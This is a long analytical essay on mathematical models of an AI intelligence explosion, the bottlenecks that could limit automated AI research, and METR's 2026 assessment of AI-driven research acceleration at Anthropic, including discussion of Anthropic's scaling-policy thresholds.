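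So growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Continuous models also allow this, but only in a narrow range of cases. One example is dA/dt = A × log(A), which could describe AI researchers becoming a little more productive as their number grows. Doublings that take 12 months, then 6, 4 and 3 roughly follow this pattern. Moravec had already found that such growth never reaches infinity, but that squaring the logarithm is enough to make it do so. Ord considers this intermediate kind of growth the default form of an explosion in models with rounds of a definite length, because few processes can keep shortening their rounds towards zero.

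### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Solomonoff (1985) gave an early mathematical model of the explosion in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists, who would speed up the improvement further.

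Solomonoff's equations reach infinity at a date that depends on annual spending. If people spent enough each year to buy computing power equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, infinity would come in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, and noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought a growth factor of at least 100 in the 11 years very likely. He compared the effect to seeing relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers all arrive in a single year.

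Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving computer chips, and run on the chips they improve. Doubling the speed of the chips doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time in years is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, the model has gone through infinitely many doublings. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce a new kind of chip. The first four doublings take the same time as before, so chips are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, every doubling takes three months. At the end of the fourth year, when the original model reaches infinity, the chips are only 32 times as fast as at the start. After ten years they are about 540 million times as fast. Growth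 is now exponential, but by a factor of 16 a year, compared with about 1.4 when the process began.

Computing power can reach infinity in a finite time under weaker assumptions than a steady doubling. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) related computing power to the world's stock of knowledge, which the computers themselves increased. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplied the effect of all the others, but called this too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. Growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but computing power still reaches infinity in a finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. The square could arise because knowledge both makes each computer faster and increases the number of computers. Like Jones's equation, though, this model has no delay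 between a discovery and its use.

In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff also suggested that a machine with several times the capacity would be much more than several times as productive, which would make an explosion easier. Human scientists can share only what they put into words, whereas each part of one large machine would have quick access to all the information in the other parts. In Jones's equation, this would mean a λ greater than one. This is a reasonable objection to estimating λ for machines from human research teams, but Solomonoff gave no measurements to support it.

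### The likely phases, and what would end them

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall to almost zero. Feedback loops in AI development take decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system. For example, an AI agent could keep rewriting the program that organises its work, but would probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Forethought points out that more efficient methods could also shorten training runs, so generation times may fall a long way, though it doesn't claim that they could fall forever.

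If each round improves capability by a constant factor and there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases:

1. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds stop getting shorter, and growth continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate.
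4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The example with the three-month floor goes through the second and third phases. The growth rate could therefore stop rising long before capability stopped growing. However, the example assumes a constant improvement per round. If the improvements shrank, the steady exponential phase would be short or might not occur at all.

Several limits could put a ceiling on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose games heavily stacked against it, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Its resources would also limit it, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. These limits are very distant, but Ord lists others that could come much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the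 best possible neural network may fall far short of some other way of using the same chips. Training data may lack information that people never put into words. The first system may also have a flaw that stops self-improvement early.

An intelligence explosion would produce near-perfect rationality, as writers sometimes assume, only if no lower limit stopped it first, and different explosions might stop at different levels. Sandberg (2018) found that computing was still far from its physical limits on processing speed, but that communication and sensing had already reached theirs. He also thought that better algorithms might be just as powerful as faster hardware, but that they were hard to predict or bound. Algorithms have improved unevenly. Forethought cites a general analysis which found that nearly half of algorithm types had gained almost no efficiency on large problems over several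 decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average.

The growth equations can still be useful when growth has a ceiling. World population, Thorstad's example of fast growth that didn't last, long followed such an equation. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

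### A model with delays and a hardening frontier

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a delay and a ceiling in one model. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI research ability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor example, the threshold is one. Above it, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below it the effect fades.

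More chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R, because the gains come faster but so do the harder problems. Fast progress alone therefore does not show that AI research has become self-amplifying. The time each cycle takes also limits the speed of growth. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however many chips the laboratory has. As capability nears the limit of current methods, σ rises and eventually pushes R below one, unless a scientific breakthrough opens up new room for improvement.

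Burtsev illustrates this with imagined timelines from human-level AI to superintelligence. They all use a six-month delay and differ only in the strength of the feedback. The transition takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. An explosion by the wider definition therefore doesn't need rounds that shrink towards zero. Even feedback that never reaches the threshold shortens the transition to about 53 years. Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, and no one has directly measured most of them, so the timelines aren't forecasts.

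He also applies the model to several laboratories at once. Because improvements spread between them, the group can have an R above one even when each laboratory's own R is below one. So self-amplifying progress doesn't have to happen within a single company.

### What the numbers measure

All of these models represent capability as a number, and the choice of measure affects what they can show. Software efficiency is a popular choice because it is measurable. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image recognition at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. New abilities are harder to quantify. ChatGPT, for example, was a version of an existing model, GPT-3.5, that could hold a useful conversation, and it isn't clear how many doublings that improvement represents on any measure.

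Ord says that the model built on Jones's equation describes a "labour explosion", in which efficiency gains let the same chips run more and more AI researchers without making each one more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. This seems right if they can already do every part of the research. But even unlimited compute might not produce skill in areas where there is no clear way to check answers, since much recent progress has relied on automatic checking. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could get better and better at optimising its own training without a similar acceleration elsewhere.

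Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it, a problem that affected the proportionality thesis too. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This weakens some of Thorstad's evidence, which included linear gains in chess.

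Growth to infinity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level, so does its logarithm. But it does matter whether the scale has a maximum. A system that does 99% of its tasks correctly fails once in every 100 tasks on average. At 99.9% it fails once in every 1,000, and at 100% it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, even though the system has only learned to do one kind of task perfectly. The first mathematical description of a black hole similarly contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

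Ord thinks the same could happen with the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is based on how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long they were, but it might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

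Even a good measure of capability couldn't show for certain that growth was heading for infinity. Suppose capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its original level after a year, but it would never become infinite. Many people would nonetheless take the first three months as a sign of a coming singularity. The outcome depends on later returns and generation times, which a few months of measurements can't establish. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the later training that uses automatically checked answers.

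## What could hold automated AI research back

The growth equations show what would happen if AI systems did all of AI research and nothing else ran short. In practice, good ideas might become too hard to find (diminishing returns), chips or data might run out, people might still be needed for part of the work, and some steps might take months however clever the researchers were. Chan and colleagues looked for evidence on each of these limits and concluded that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. The evidence includes numerical estimates of the threshold only for diminishing returns.

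### Ideas that get harder to find

The standard evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Across many industries, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Chip makers, for example, kept doubling chip density every two years, but this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

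The same figures also support the possibility of an intelligence explosion, although they look like strong evidence against one. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times, which gives an r of almost five. If every doubling in density had also doubled the number of researchers, the industry would have had far more of them than it needed to keep up that pace. The r for labour alone is lower, because Bloom and colleagues measured research spending, which includes equipment. Still, r can stay above one even as ideas get much harder to find.

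Chan and colleagues estimate that if research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by the same factor.

For AI itself, they rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes an r below one.

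Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

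This calculation starts from full automation and assumes that r stays constant, that compute and data never run short, and that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality. It also uses a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's equation, λ is normally at most 1. With the same r, a λ of 1 would lengthen the 17 months to about 23, and a λ of 0.6 would lengthen them to about three years.

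One possible explanation is that the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with progress that more compute made possible, in which case r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. But r might also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and because one brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than a huge number of mediocre ones. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe much faster growth.

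The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. In their November 2026 post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Smith (2026) summarises the post in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

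Garicano and Imas's finding conflicts less with Ho and Whitfill than it seems to. A β of 1.01 already means that ideas are getting much harder to find, because with a constant number of researchers, percentage growth would halve each time efficiency doubled. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the growing workforce can make up for this. The rising price of progress also partly reflects how progress is measured. If a capability score rises with the logarithm of compute, each additional point requires a larger increase in compute even when ideas are no harder to find. But the finding makes it important to know how much of past progress depended on rising budgets, since a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

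There is also some evidence that AI systems run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human researchers cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, though, and better agents might find harder improvements.

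### Whether experiments need more chips

Millions of automated AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its severity depends on whether research labour and compute are what economists call gross complements, meaning that a shortage of one severely limits what the other can achieve. If they are gross substitutes, more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other.

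A common formula from economics shows how much depends on this. Let L be research labour and E the compute for experiments, both starting at 1:

research output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1, the two are complements, so a hundredfold increase in labour almost doubles output, and no increase, however large, can more than double it. With ρ = 0.5, they are substitutes, and the same hundredfold increase multiplies output by about 30.

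Whitfill and Wu point out that labour can partly replace experiments if researchers design them more carefully or choose better ones to run. They tried to estimate how much labour can replace compute from changes in their relative prices. If companies buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper, the two are probably substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes both Whitfill and Wu, say the results were inconclusive.

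The main difficulty is that nobody knows how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a laboratory has to test each idea at one hundredth of the size of its next big training run. Doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips do twice as much experimental work. But it also doubles the effective size of the big run, so each test has to be twice as large and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow in this way, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible.

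Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this. However, some improvements show their full value only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for initial training have become 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If new algorithms keep needing more compute to be useful, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress.

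Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their runs kept getting larger, so they had little reason to look for other kinds. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that suit those chips, as university labs with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, but past progress can't confirm it, since compute was growing the whole time.

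Companies could help settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

If compute turns out to be a bottleneck, the pace of AI progress will depend on how quickly companies can get more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, but this loop is slower because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres. Local opposition can also block construction, and it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

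### Whether training data runs out

AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that experts write for them. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them at the task.

In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by training models on their own attempts at problems, which are checked automatically. This method also suits much of AI research. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether training got faster.

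The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies heavily on this point. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. Smith quotes his reasons: results in AI research can be checked much as they can in mathematics, and progress in both often comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error.

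This answer seems good for research that makes training cheaper or faster. It is weaker for subjects such as biology, where checking a solution may require slow, expensive experiments with noisy results. Having many practice tasks also doesn't guarantee a wide variety of them, because a person or an AI system has to define success for each one.

Researchers also disagree about how much data has mattered so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most progress in algorithms was really progress in data, and another that most of it helped developers get more out of the data they had. They think filtering text for initial training probably gave a one-time boost, but data for post-training might keep growing if AI systems can help produce it.

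### Work that people still have to do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90% of the work instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. More generally, if a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of the work AI cannot speed up | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
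|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |

Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and continue through nights and weekends. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, research as a whole would be only about 8.5 times as fast.

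The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation), gives a more general model. In it, the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If abundant AI work can partly replace a slow human task, for example because better planning leaves fewer decisions for people to make, the bottleneck is weaker than the table suggests.

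Even a strict tenfold limit leaves room for an intelligence explosion in the wider sense. If ideas did not get harder to find, research that went ten times as fast would fit five years of progress into six months. The limit also rises as AI automates more of the work. If AI learned to do half of the remaining tenth, research could go up to 20 times as fast. But research would keep accelerating only if AI kept taking over more of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

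Cunningham and colleagues also say that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. One candidate is "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The evidence is mixed. They cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI systems weak both in taste and in carrying out the work. People might also choose to keep some of the work for themselves. If a company or government insisted on human approval for important decisions, the time this took would limit the speed of research in the same way as a task that is hard to automate.

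### Steps that take a fixed time

Extra researchers don't necessarily shorten a three-month training run. If every new generation of AI needed such a run, there could be at most four generations a year, which is why Ord considers generation time so important.

Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months leaves out the time it takes to train new full-size models. In their calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks, so most of the tenfold acceleration would have to happen without waiting for a new full-size training run to finish.

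Further post-training of the same model and shorter initial training could both reduce delays, but a laboratory can't use the same efficiency gain twice. If a new algorithm halves the compute that training requires, the laboratory can produce an equally good model in half the time, a better model in the same time, or something in between. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far further post-training or shorter initial training can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as initial training would hold progress back.

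### How strong the feedback is now

Most of these limits affect how much a better AI model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this speedup. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from results on many tests. One point is a small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

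The feedback loop in their calculation has three parts:

1. A more capable model raises research productivity. The size of this effect is the unknown.
2. Higher research productivity makes algorithms more efficient. Efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that 1% more research effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
3. More efficient algorithms raise capability. Judging from how ECI scores rise with compute, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

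Suppose one extra ECI point makes research 15% more productive. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point (15 × 0.065). This matches the original gain, so 15% is roughly the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point in the next round and about a third of a point in the one after, so the effect fades.

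This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only about 2% to 4% per point. But one of the estimates they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which an effect of 9% would exceed.

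In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam puts AI much further from the threshold. He calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% would take less than a doubling. He says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each ECI point on research has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the period since early 2025 may therefore understate what the latest models contribute. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

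### Why 9% is compatible with an r above one

AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, even though r is probably above one, because an r above one is enough only when AI does all of the research. Under full automation, a 1% gain in software efficiency provides 1% more research labour. Today it provides less, because people still do part of the work and research also depends on chips for experiments.

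Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a 1% gain in efficiency now raises research effort by only about 0.6% (0.065 points at 9% each), so acceleration would sustain itself only if r were above about 1.7. The average estimates that Chan and colleagues use give an r of about 1.4, which is too low today but would be high enough under full automation. The comparison is approximate because Cunningham and colleagues include chips in research effort, while Chan and colleagues count only labour.

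The same arithmetic suggests that acceleration could become self-sustaining before AI fully automates research. With an r of 1.4, this would happen if a 1% gain in efficiency raised research effort by a little over 0.7%. If r is below one, even full automation would not sustain the acceleration without enough feedback from another source, such as rising revenue that pays for more chips.

### Narrow progress and growth spurts

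Even if the feedback loop passed the threshold, it might speed up only some of AI's abilities. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms. The broad abilities that matter to the economy might depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Each doubling of efficiency could then improve these broad abilities less than the last, so that they advanced at an ordinary pace.

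Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress remains slow in fields where results are harder to check. But narrow work could also produce broad gains. A system working only to raise its test score, for instance, might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help it with almost everything.

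Even narrow progress might come in spurts. In the earlier case, two training processes use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 82% more efficient. The next tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by only 9%, and the one after that by less than 1%.

Such a spurt would stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process, which could start another spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less in designing new network architectures. They therefore want to know which kinds of algorithms are improving fastest with AI's help. If AI mostly helps in areas with little room left for improvement, the spurt will probably be short.

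## What has been measured inside AI companies up to late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from public test scores and engineers' impressions. AI companies have much better evidence, including test results for models they haven't released, but outsiders rarely see it. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine a large amount of this evidence. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

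### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work done from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, the growth of training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, the size of its workforce and its spending on AI agents. Anthropic provided most of what METR asked for, but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

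METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Press accounts also quote a wider range, from 1.3 to 3. The narrower range is the statistical uncertainty in the AECI calculation, while the wider one expresses the uncertainty in METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR says a true figure close to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project share this view.

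The result depends partly on models the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to the inclusion of the newer, unreleased models. These internal models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after it. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have reached that conclusion.

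METR gives several reasons why 1.9 might be too high. AECI uses tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved less on other kinds of work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

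Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on this evidence but couldn't show it to them. It admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

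Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give others a roadmap. He also said many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

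This seems to be decent evidence that something has changed at Anthropic. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the companies give it free access to their models. Its staff also hadn't expected a large acceleration. But the figure covers only one company over one year, and the strongest evidence for it is secret.

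### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as more chips or better staff. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports METR's best guess as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

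AI contributes to research mostly by helping human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI's fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, although METR saw some signs that they will soon matter more.

In informal Slack polls, company staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

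People can be wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used models from early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer ones do save developers time. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on the use of Claude provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

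In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approaches the question from the other end. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She asks how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace, and gets to roughly tenfold in three steps:

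1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to speed up by more than the total. For example, if algorithms originally provided half of the growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double it. Cotra's range is about two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra compute, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
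3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to the factor of 12 that staff report. But her calculation is also consistent with much lower or higher figures, and it assumes that AI caused the doubling.

A true tenfold gain would also be remarkable because researchers describe themselves as still leading parts of the work. If even a tenth of the work stayed at its old speed, the overall gain could not exceed tenfold, so AI would have to be speeding up nearly everything researchers do, including the parts they lead. If that seems unlikely, then AI probably explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or research depends more on labour than Cotra assumes.

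In the earlier example where labour and compute were strict complements, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, so extra labour alone could never make algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. If AI labour did cause most of the acceleration, and Anthropic did not expand its compute for experiments unusually quickly at the same time, the strictest version of the compute bottleneck is probably wrong.

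### Anthropic's own index and its threshold

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research therefore requires AI to also speed up much of the work that people lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

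In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extended the index's trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and that research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the trend covers only a few months, and the easiest work to hand over probably went first, so the last tenth of the work could take much longer than the first quarter.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, Anthropic has also committed to a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 treats the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster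 growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly:

- In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In September, it reported that it had not found a sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.
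- In early November, in the filing for its planned share offering, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

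METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Based on METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

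METR's confidence interval includes values on both sides of two, so asking whether the true number is 1.9 or 2.1 isn't very informative. The difference matters for Anthropic's commitments, however, because if the company can choose whether to call the number "nearly two" or "about two", it can choose when its own rule applies. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

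OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment, and says it is making strong progress, The Indian Express reports. The goal sets a date for a capability rather than a target for research speed, so OpenAI could reach it without doubling its pace of research, or double its pace well before reaching it.

### The evidence on the other side

The strongest doubts are about work that is harder to specify than a test question. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour neat tasks because a program has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong. He compares forecasts built on such tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that real work is much messier and that the tasks AI can complete in it are much shorter.

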